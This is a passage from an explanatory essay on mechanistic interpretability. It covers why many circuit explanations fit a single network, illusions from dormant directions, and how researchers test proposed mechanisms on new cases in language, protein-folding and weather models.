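The last row comes from an algorithm-first search. A mapping assigns each variable of the algorithm to a group of neurons and defines which activations count as 0 and which as 1. A mapping is perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The count of minimal mappings excludes any mapping that a broader one already includes. Both candidate algorithms had perfect mappings, so the search did not determine which algorithm the model uses or where it is located.

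One circuit can have many interpretations because a neuron can act as different gates depending on where the investigator puts the cut-off. In the two-neuron network above, neuron 1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an "either" gate, while one between 1 and 2 makes it a "both" gate. Only "either" fits the rest of that network, but in larger networks more combinations fit. In a second XOR network that Méloux and colleagues examined, one neuron was a "not both" gate with a cut-off of −0.003 and a "neither" gate with a cut-off of 0.321. Its circuit had 24 complete interpretations.

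The total of 45,543 overstates the problem. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit, and the interpretations only had to be consistent with the neurons' activations, without passing any interchange interventions. Causal alignment was much more selective. Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth in the second network, and only four had a perfect mapping. Still, even this test, the strictest they used, did not narrow the candidates to one.

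Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time.

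When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, fewer explanations fit as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no significant change beyond four. This gives some support to the idea that fewer mechanisms can produce more demanding behaviour, though many explanations still fit with six gates.

These are toy networks, and a transformer trained on a lot of text may behave differently. Méloux and colleagues took a step towards larger models by testing a network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers do. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it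 would.

### When different circuits do the same thing

In the count of 85 circuits, every difference in structure counts as a different explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue sequences of unrelated words such as A B C D … A B C, where the answer is D. Each sequence used words from one of four frequency bands, from less to more common in the training text, or from a mixture of all four. Word frequency doesn't change the copying rule, so the models didn't obviously need a different mechanism for each band. The researchers ran the ACDC search three times for each of the five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

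In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable, and someone who compared only the diagrams could have concluded that the model handles rare words with partly separate mechanisms.

To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found for only one of the five bands and added them to the connections common to all five. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with their own band. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the connections' own band. Interchange interventions also suggested little specialisation. When the team copied activations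 from a sequence in one band into a sequence in another, the four larger models gave the source sequence's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both sequences came from the same band.

They call this phantom specialization, where circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute. The likely cause is redundancy, which lets ACDC keep different connections in different searches.

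Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections that appeared in all five did much worse, recovering only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. Redundancy would also explain this gap. Suppose two heads can each supply an answer and each search keeps one at random. All five searches will keep the same head only 1 time in 16, so requiring all five usually discards both. But one of the two must appear in at least three searches, so a majority rule always keeps one.

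The looser scoring mentioned earlier, which also counts connections the search rejected, would have hidden all this. In Pythia-1.4b, it raised the accuracy of the small core shared by all five conditions from about 12% to about 97%, which made a very incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. In Pythia-70m, it raised accuracy by only 22 percentage points.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect one when it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. The procedure that had found no specialisation in Pythia detected two mechanisms in all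 six. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on one rule, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This control is good evidence that the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them. The Pythia result covers only one model family and mainly one task, although a smaller study of subject-verb agreement found the same pattern. The circuits also don't distinguish between word positions, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions without the tests showing it.

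This makes the first result from the XOR network less worrying. Many of the 85 circuits may be different selections from one mechanism with redundant parts, much as Yavuz's separate groups of neurons could each change an answer by adding to the same total. But it doesn't help with the 536 interpretations per circuit, or with two different algorithms that both align perfectly. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that their circuits do the same thing, but not that only one description of it fits.

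*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To run the test, they make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they don't, the two networks probably share an interpretation.

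The method was calibrated on 600 transformers built from six known programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so whether two sorting programs count as one mechanism depends on how fine a distinction the investigator needs. The method also relies on having found the right circuit, because a variant that changes a component the network uses would no longer implement the same algorithm.

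### Maps that can align any algorithm

So far, an algorithm's variables have corresponded to particular neurons, but a network may instead spread a variable over thousands of them. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between two runs, then translate the result back. DAS, the method used to look for the carry, allows only linear maps that in effect rotate the axes, but the definition of causal alignment also allows nonlinear maps.

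Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this limit, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs it. Their proof assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- for every layer and every possible output, some activations produce that output
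- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network performs the task correctly.

The assumptions suggest that this works because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself. If every input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can recover the input from them and calculate every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map needs activations that make the network give the algorithm's new answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. If BERT met these conditions, an investigator could align it perfectly with an algorithm that finds Ireland's place in an alphabetical list of countries and reads off the matching entry in a list of capitals.

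The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models for the task with Mary and John. The maps reached almost 100% interchange intervention accuracy even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave almost perfect alignment at every stage, including before training.

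The accuracy of linear maps on the same model, by contrast, rose roughly in line with the model's own and came close to perfect only at the end of training. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps also did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the earlier layers held the information in a more accessible form. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. Restricting the map makes its success informative because the map can then fail.

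A linear map can miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, which researchers have found evidence of, but an unrestricted map can find a mechanism that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between. They lean towards linear maps for the Mary and John task but admit that they can't formally justify this. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, so even linear maps may have learned some of the task.

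Testing a map on new material is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. A map that captured how the model detects a repeated name should have worked for any name.

Neither safeguard guarantees that the explanation found is the only one that fits. The 159 mappings in the XOR network assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, with no alignment map that could have produced the match itself.

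### Dormant pathways

Even a linear direction that passes an interchange test may play no part in the network's normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden neurons that simply returns its input. Neurons 1 and 3 copy the input, neuron 2 is always 0, and the output is

2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3

Neuron 1 is disconnected, since nothing reads it. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never changes. Neuron 3 does all the work. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and copies in activations from a run on the input 5:

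| What the researcher copies | Neurons 1, 2 and 3 afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The patch in the last row works as well as copying neuron 3. The two runs differ along the patched direction only because neuron 1 differs. But the patch changes neurons 1 and 2 by the same amount, so it turns on neuron 2, which adds 4 to the output. A researcher who saw only the result would think they had found where the network stores its input.

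Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search one MLP layer for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. Patching along this direction cut the margin for the right name by 47%, even though replacing the layer's entire activation slightly increased the margin. They then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. Patching along the rest cut the margin by only 13.5%, so most of the effect had depended on a part that normally has no effect on the output. This can easily happen in MLP layers, because in GPT-2 small the output weights ignore at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions.

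A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it cut the margin by 141%, so on average the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one. With the ignored part removed, patching still cut the margin by 128%. Anyone who finds a direction in an MLP layer can run this comparison with little effort.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues similarly concede that rotating the three-neuron network's axes makes the supposedly illusory direction take over the role of neuron 3, so which direction is the real one depends on the choice of axes. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation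 would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with those of other components. The objection has less force there because the boundaries between components are part of the architecture.

According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that an explanation found with DAS remains useful because people can use it to predict and control the model. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Intervening on a dormant direction can change which name GPT-2 prefers, but that doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

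### Whether the explanation has to be unique

One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Classical mechanics offers a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

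Of the four claims called trust, this response supports the one about contribution, as long as the component is active in normal runs and not only when someone patches it. The claim about reliability doesn't need this support because it never depended on an explanation. The response doesn't support the claim about a component's job. An explanation that describes a neuron as an "either" gate and another that describes it as a "both" gate may both be useful, but their usefulness doesn't establish that the neuron's job is to detect "either".

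Stricter causal criteria can each rule out some rival explanations that would otherwise pass. Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing two requirements from the wider theory of causal abstraction: an explanation should account for every state of the network, and researchers should have a causal reason for leaving out any component. Limiting alignment maps to linear ones, testing them on new names and removing the ignored part of a direction are narrower criteria of the same kind. Nobody has shown that these criteria together leave only one explanation in a large model, and a criterion that is too strict could reject the right explanation.

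If several explanations still pass, researchers can compare their quality. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case where this was necessary because two research teams studying the same algorithmic task gave seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. The paper collects features that should make an explanation more likely to be true, which it calls explanatory virtues, and treats simplicity as one of the most important. But researchers can measure simplicity by the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently.

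Another virtue is being hard to vary, which means that no small change would improve the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation E as

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. Suppose the first term is −20 and the complexity is 50, so the score is −70. Adding a special case that raises the first term to −16 and the complexity to 60 lowers the score to −76, so the exception isn't worth making. If the same addition raised the first term to −5, the score would improve to −65, and the original explanation would have been too easy to vary.

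They also value explanations that cover many behaviours with the same parts, and fruitful ones that predict data nobody had when the explanation was made. They consider compact proofs a promising way to combine several virtues. Researchers using this method turn an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy or a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to do this usefully for much larger models.

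Virtues such as simplicity and fruitfulness give a reason to prefer one account of a component's job, but a weak one if the preference rests mostly on simplicity. Training rewards correct outputs, so a network may have learned a more complicated method than the simplest one that fits. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Fruitfulness is stronger evidence because an explanation can fail that test.

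Researchers can also repeat the search and keep only the components that recur, as Bayat Makou and colleagues advise. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same frequency band. A connection that most searches select is less likely to have been selected by accident, which supports the claim that it contributes. Dai and colleagues similarly kept only the BERT neurons that recurred across different wordings of a fact. But a neuron that appears in every search can still have several interpretations, so recurrence doesn't show that the Dublin neurons store the capital.

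None of these responses shows that a component tracks something in the world. Even if an investigator proved that exactly one mechanism in a model produces "Yangon" as the capital of Myanmar, the answer would still be out of date.

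## Testing the proposed mechanism on cases outside the record of success

When several explanations of a network pass the same ablation and patching tests, an investigator can look for inputs where their predictions differ. An explanation that fits known behaviour should also predict untested behaviour. Predictions of failure are especially informative, because almost any explanation of a successful model implies that the model will keep succeeding.

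Bayes' theorem shows how large the difference can be. The earlier example of an explanation that had passed a weak test left it with only a 23% chance of being correct. Suppose it implies that the model will answer another ordinary question correctly, which happens 95% of the time if the explanation is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong. A correct answer raises its probability only to

0.23 × 0.95 / (0.23 × 0.95 + 0.77 × 0.90) = 0.24

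Suppose the proposed explanation implies that the model will get a certain unusual question wrong. The model would fail 90% of the time if the explanation is right and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the model does fail, the probability that the explanation is right rises from about 0.23 to 0.73.

### From a mechanism to a forecast

The investigator first writes down what the mechanism implies for unexamined cases, roughly how large the effect should be, and which result would count against the mechanism. McCormick asks researchers to publish such "explicit falsifiers" when several mechanisms fit their data.

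The next step is to choose inputs on which the rival mechanisms disagree. Suppose one account of the Dublin neurons is that they link Ireland to its capital, and a rival account is that they respond when "Ireland" and "capital" occur together. Both fit the results on "The capital of Ireland is __". A sentence like "Ireland is governed from __" asks for the same city without using the word "capital":

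| On "Ireland is governed from __" | Neurons link Ireland to its capital | Neurons respond to the two words |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the two neurons | High | Low |
| Effect of zeroing them on the margin for "Dublin" | Clear drop | Little change |

The investigator then runs the model on the new inputs and records its answers. This tests the behaviour of the whole model, so if BERT fails on the new sentence, the cause could lie anywhere in the network. To learn about the two neurons, the investigator has to intervene on them in the same cases. If BERT answers "Dublin" and zeroing the neurons makes no difference, it didn't need them for that answer, and the investigator has to narrow the claim about what they do.

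### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Co-folding models predict a protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule attached to it, such as a drug. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold3, the co-folding successor to AlphaFold2, placed about 81% of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

A model could have achieved this record by computing how the atoms attract and repel each other, or by matching the protein to similar ones and putting the molecule where they hold theirs. The two mechanisms mostly give the same predictions for natural proteins, so testing more of those would do little to distinguish them. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered the proteins instead. In CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule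 ATP, they replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. They ran four co-folding models on the altered enzyme and used physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in place.

| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | ATP bound in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All found the binding site |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All kept ATP in much the same position |
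| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two kept ATP entirely in the site, and the others stayed biased towards it |
| An amino acid unlike the original | 0% | ATP stayed in the original site |

The glycine row is weak evidence against the models, because ATP often stayed bound in the simulation there too. The last two rows are much stronger evidence, because the new side chains leave no room for ATP and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

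CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. But three of the four models did the same with MEK1, a protein that none of them had trained on. Masters and colleagues also made the three kinds of change to 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. More than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. AlphaFold3's confidence score was little help in spotting these errors. Among complexes with a score above 80, it still put 42% to 52% of the molecules in their original position, compared with 78% before the changes.

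Changing the molecule gave more mixed results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which removes its ability to form hydrogen bonds with the protein. In the simulations, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group, 6% with two and never with three or more. AlphaFold3 gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket, while Boltz-1 still placed it close to the original site with all the methyl groups attached. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. The researchers count this as the expected response, but in their own simulations the sugar usually stayed bound until the second was added.

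These failures seem to conflict with earlier evidence about AlphaFold2. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave it candidate structures for proteins but withheld the related sequences it normally uses. AlphaFold2 still ranked the candidates by quality very well. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that it had learned something like an energy function, which scores how stable a structure is, and that it used the related sequences to find promising structures to score.

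Both findings could be right, since they concern different models and tasks. A model could be good at scoring a protein's fold while relying on related sequences to place a small molecule. Masters and colleagues give a similar explanation. After a handful of mutations, a database search probably still returns the same related sequences and known structures, so most of the model's input doesn't change. Someone could test this by withholding that information and checking whether the models then respond to the altered site.

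### Changing charge inside a folding model

Masters and colleagues changed only the models' inputs. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) intervened inside three models: ESMFold, OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold2) and Boltz-1, which was also one of the four co-folding models. They studied how a model comes to predict a helix or a hairpin (two strands lying side by side) for a stretch of protein. Opposite charges on the facing strands help hold a natural hairpin together.

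Each model keeps a vector for every amino acid in the sequence. Lu and colleagues averaged these vectors over positively charged amino acids, subtracted the average over negatively charged ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a "charge direction" v. They then took proteins with two neighbouring helices and replaced each vector s with

s + αv in the first helix

s − αv in the second

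where α sets the strength of the change. The amino acids themselves stayed the same. If the models use this direction as charge, the two segments should attract each other and form a hairpin. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge should push them apart.

Both forecasts were correct. Opposite charges produced hairpins in all three models, mainly when the researchers intervened in early blocks of the network. In ESMFold, like charges moved the strands about 10 ångströms farther apart. The distance changed smoothly with α, and random directions of matched size had weaker effects. Steering a second direction, for how strongly an amino acid avoids water, made the water-avoiding side of a helix more exposed, by 43 percentage points in ESMFold, 39 in OpenFold and 24 in Boltz-1.

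This is good evidence about what a component does, because describing it as "charge" implied that opposite interventions would have opposite results. It is weaker evidence that the models fold proteins as nature does, because some interventions caused broken chains or overlapping atoms, and no experiment has shown that a real protein would take the new shapes.

It also doesn't guarantee that the model as a whole will treat charge correctly. In another test, Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. Boltz-1 and AlphaFold3 partly moved the molecule out only when it carried three positive charges, and the other two models hardly moved it at all. A charge component can work correctly in one part of a prediction while other influences, such as training on similar pockets, outweigh it in another.

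Checking a mechanism against textbooks is easier than testing a forecast, but less informative. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) describes a circuit of named concepts inside ESMFold and reports that known biochemistry supports about 73% of its connections. This agreement is encouraging, but whoever names the concepts usually knows the biochemistry already, which may influence the names. The other connections could be errors or something new, and intervening on them would be a harder test of the circuit.

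### Artificial disturbances in a weather model

In Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, the subject is Pangu-Weather, a model trained on past weather without any equations for how air moves. The two researchers gave it situations unlike any in its training data, starting from an average atmosphere that they held still. If N is one step of the model, x the state of the atmosphere and x̄ the seasonal average, each new state is

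x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

The term in square brackets is the change the model would make to the average atmosphere. Subtracting it keeps that atmosphere constant unless the researchers add heating, f, or disturb the starting state, so any later change is a response to what they did.

| Disturbance | Response |
|---|---|
| Weak, steady heating in the tropics | Waves spread gradually to higher latitudes over 20 days |
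| A trough in the winter jet stream over the Pacific | Storms with fronts formed and spread downstream |
| Low pressure at altitude, with no wind | Air flowed inwards and then turned to blow around the low within about 6 hours |
| A low over the subtropical Atlantic in summer | It became a hurricane if it started more than about 5 hPa deep |

The third test, a strong low with no wind, is especially demanding because such a state almost never occurs in real weather outside the deep tropics. The wind turned clockwise, as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere, and turned more slowly when the low was on the equator. In the hurricane test, a storm that otherwise grew quickly died out when all water vapour was removed.

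Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance in Pangu-Weather to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the model's training prevents this. They were wrong, which makes it less likely that they chose tests the model would pass. However, they compared its responses with known outcomes and theory, and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. Their results support the claim that Pangu-Weather produces realistic kinds of responses more strongly than the claim that the responses are the right size.

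Other tests have found physical inconsistencies. Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF examined winds that depart from the usual balance between pressure and rotation, and concluded that Pangu-Weather's forecasts lack the physical consistency of those from physics-based models. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) gives Storm Ciarán as another example. Machine learning models captured its track well but generally underestimated its strongest winds, and they sometimes poorly represented the processes that strengthened the storm.

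Part of the reason may be how these models are trained. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 20 units at either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecast that picks one town has a squared error of 0 half the time and 20² + 20² = 800 the other half, for an average of 400. A forecast of a 10-unit drop at both towns has a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200. Training to reduce squared error therefore favors the 10-unit forecast, even though the storm will not lower the pressure at both towns.

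Ben-Bouallègue separates three ways of judging a forecast. Verification measures how close the forecast came to what happened, diagnostics check whether forecasts have the same overall statistics as real weather, and falsification tests whether a forecast is possible under established physics. The blurred storm does well on verification and badly on the other two. Forecasters don't yet have an agreed way to quantify physical realism, and Ben-Bouallègue notes that some users may not need forecasts to be physically realistic. Realism matters more to someone who wants to rely on the model in a changed climate, where past accuracy is a weaker guide.

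All three evaluate the model's output. A forecast that violates physics is evidence against any claim that the model computes weather correctly, but it doesn't show which component is at fault.

### A hurricane feature in GraphCast

To test a component of the weather model GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette (*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of its eighth layer. One feature was active mostly where there were tropical cyclones. On its own, it identified them with a score of 0.48, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best single neuron scored 0.01.

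A feature like this might respond only to spinning air, which hurricanes share with other weather. To see how changing the feature would affect the forecast, MacMillan and Ouellette started GraphCast from 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was strengthening, and multiplied the feature's activation by a fixed factor at each of 40 six-hour steps. Raising the activation by 5% or 10% strengthened the predicted hurricane, and lowering it weakened the storm. A 50% increase produced a runaway storm that could not exist. In the other runs, the hurricane kept roughly the same path and died out over land.

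They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed a rule that had no part in choosing the feature. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push of the pressure gradient should roughly balance the effects of the wind's circular motion:

pressure term = v²/r + fv

where v is the wind speed, r the distance from the eye and f a number that depends on latitude. At Ida's latitude, 50 kilometres from the eye, raising the wind from 50 to 55 metres per second requires a pressure gradient about 20% steeper. An intervention that simply added wind would break the balance. For moderate changes to the feature, GraphCast's wind and pressure changed together in nearly the right proportion.

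This supports the claim that the feature contributes to the strength of forecast hurricanes. It doesn't show whether the feature represents hurricanes or spin, since adding spin at the centre of a hurricane would probably strengthen it too. MacMillan and Ouellette could distinguish the two by boosting the feature in a rotating storm that isn't a tropical cyclone. The balance may also come from later layers correcting an unrealistic state, a form of self-repair that they don't rule out.

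### Repeating both names

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is the clearest example of using a proposed mechanism to predict a language model's failures. In Wang and colleagues' account, the circuit steers attention away from the repeated name, so the model should make more mistakes when both names appear twice, as in "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of such sentences, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead of Mary's, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

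The effect went in the predicted direction, but its size didn't match the prediction. A method that only removes repeated names would have no names left to choose from and should be wrong about half the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the model handles these sentences, and that someone could have found the sentences without knowing the circuit.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on similar sentences. They also wrote a version in which Mary's name appears three times. As they read the algorithm, it should then suppress "Mary", the most repeated name, and answer "John".

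| Times "Mary" appears | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model's performance dropped, but it still scored Mary higher on average. The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, even though the algorithm attributed to the circuit should have failed on these sentences.

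Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The original circuit connects only the second "John" to the final position through the heads that detect repeats, because other words' paths had made little difference on ordinary sentences. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore kept those heads from detecting the second "Mary". The circuit gave the right answer because it could suppress only "John". That reason doesn't apply to the full model, where one of the later heads divided its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

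They then searched for new circuits on the changed sentences. The circuits they found contained every head of the original circuit and shared 92% and 85% of its connections, with a few connections added from other words. The claim that these heads contribute to the answer therefore held up well, but the three-step algorithm did not, even though it had fitted the original sentences.

### Ordinary sentences and families of prompts

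Circuits can fail without any change to the task. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. For each circuit, it paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, for a total of a million pairs. It measured the difference between the circuit's and the model's output probabilities as a divergence, which is 0 when the two match.

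| Circuit | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the indirect-object circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The data contained only eight objects, so others might also have produced bad cases. The greater-than circuit did better, with the same most likely answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

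Their test was stricter than the original tests because the replacement sentence could differ in its object and place as well as its names. But its purpose was to find failures that an average hides, and that doesn't require a million pairs. To estimate an upper limit on the divergence in 95% of cases, an investigator can test 1,282 random cases and take the value at the 96th percentile. They can then be about 95% sure that the true limit is no higher.

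Some variation between inputs is systematic. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by following the signals that made each attention head attend to a particular word. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the task with Mary and John fell into two groups, depending on whether the right answer was the first or the second name mentioned. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups based on the sentence's wording.

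One of GPT-2's name mover heads works in both groups but receives very different signals. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Someone who tested only one order of names could describe the head's input correctly for that order but be wrong about the other half of the task. The researchers found the same pattern when they translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model. The model reused components across languages, but often with language-specific signals.

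A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of those in GPT-2 passed an interpretability test. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found, when they varied word frequency, that circuits that look different can do the same thing. The groups still suggest that removing the "second item" signal would harm answers when the right name comes second and have little effect when it comes first. If it harmed both equally, the two groups would probably not be separate mechanisms.

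### An addition feature in unrelated text

Researchers had more success with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. In 2025, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features affect which others on a given prompt, to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. One feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it made answers ending in 5 more likely.

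If that description is right, the feature should also be active in texts that require the same sum without presenting it as arithmetic. The researchers looked at where else it was active and found several such texts. One was a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting about 39 minutes, where the feature was active when the model had to predict the end time of a measurement that began at minute 6. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

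The researchers found these texts partly by exploration, looking for places where the feature was active and then working out why. The intervention was a stricter test. They replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, which should give a year ending in 8, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

The new context and the intervention support the same description. A feature that responded only to the digits of "36+59" would not be expected to be active in a citation, and intervening on a feature that merely accompanied the sum would not have changed the year to the one expected. The test covers only one step, so it does not show how the model determined that a citation called for addition or where it got the year 1959.

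### After fine-tuning or an update

Even a successful forecast applies only to the weights the investigator tested, and developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on narrower data) or replace it with a newer version.

Measurements so far suggest that fine-tuning often changes a circuit's connections more than its set of components. In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues compared a Llama model with several fine-tuned versions on a task of tracking which object was in which box. Largely the same circuit performed the task in all of them, and fine-tuning mainly made it more effective. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, from 2025, examines mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning greatly improved the model. The circuits for these tasks kept most of their components, but many connections changed. The two results may differ because of the tasks,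 since the Llama model could already track objects before fine-tuning.

In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues tracked Pythia models through training and found that different attention heads could take over a role while the overall algorithm stayed the same. With longer training, a claim about an algorithm may therefore stay true after a claim about a particular head has become false. The Dublin claim is more fragile in this way because it is about two specific neurons.

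We can be least sure that a mechanism found in one model will hold in a new model, even if both do the same task. Lu and colleagues tested this by translating internal states from one protein model into another's format and patching them in. At their best, these patches worked 20% to 75% as often as patches from the receiving model itself. The models evidently share some internal organisation, but not enough to assume that a result about one holds for another.

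An investigator who keeps the written forecasts and their inputs can repeat both parts of the test after each update. Repeating only the behavioural part could miss a change inside the model. For example, an updated BERT might still output "Dublin" even though zeroing the two neurons no longer lowers the margin. In that case, either the update has changed what the answer depends on, or another component now compensates when the neurons are zeroed.

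## Deciding how far to rely on the component in use

How much a person has to know about a component depends on what they want to use it for. Suppose an updated BERT still answers "Dublin" but no longer relies on the same two neurons. That is a problem for anyone who planned to edit those neurons, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to know capital cities.

### Relying on a model without opening it

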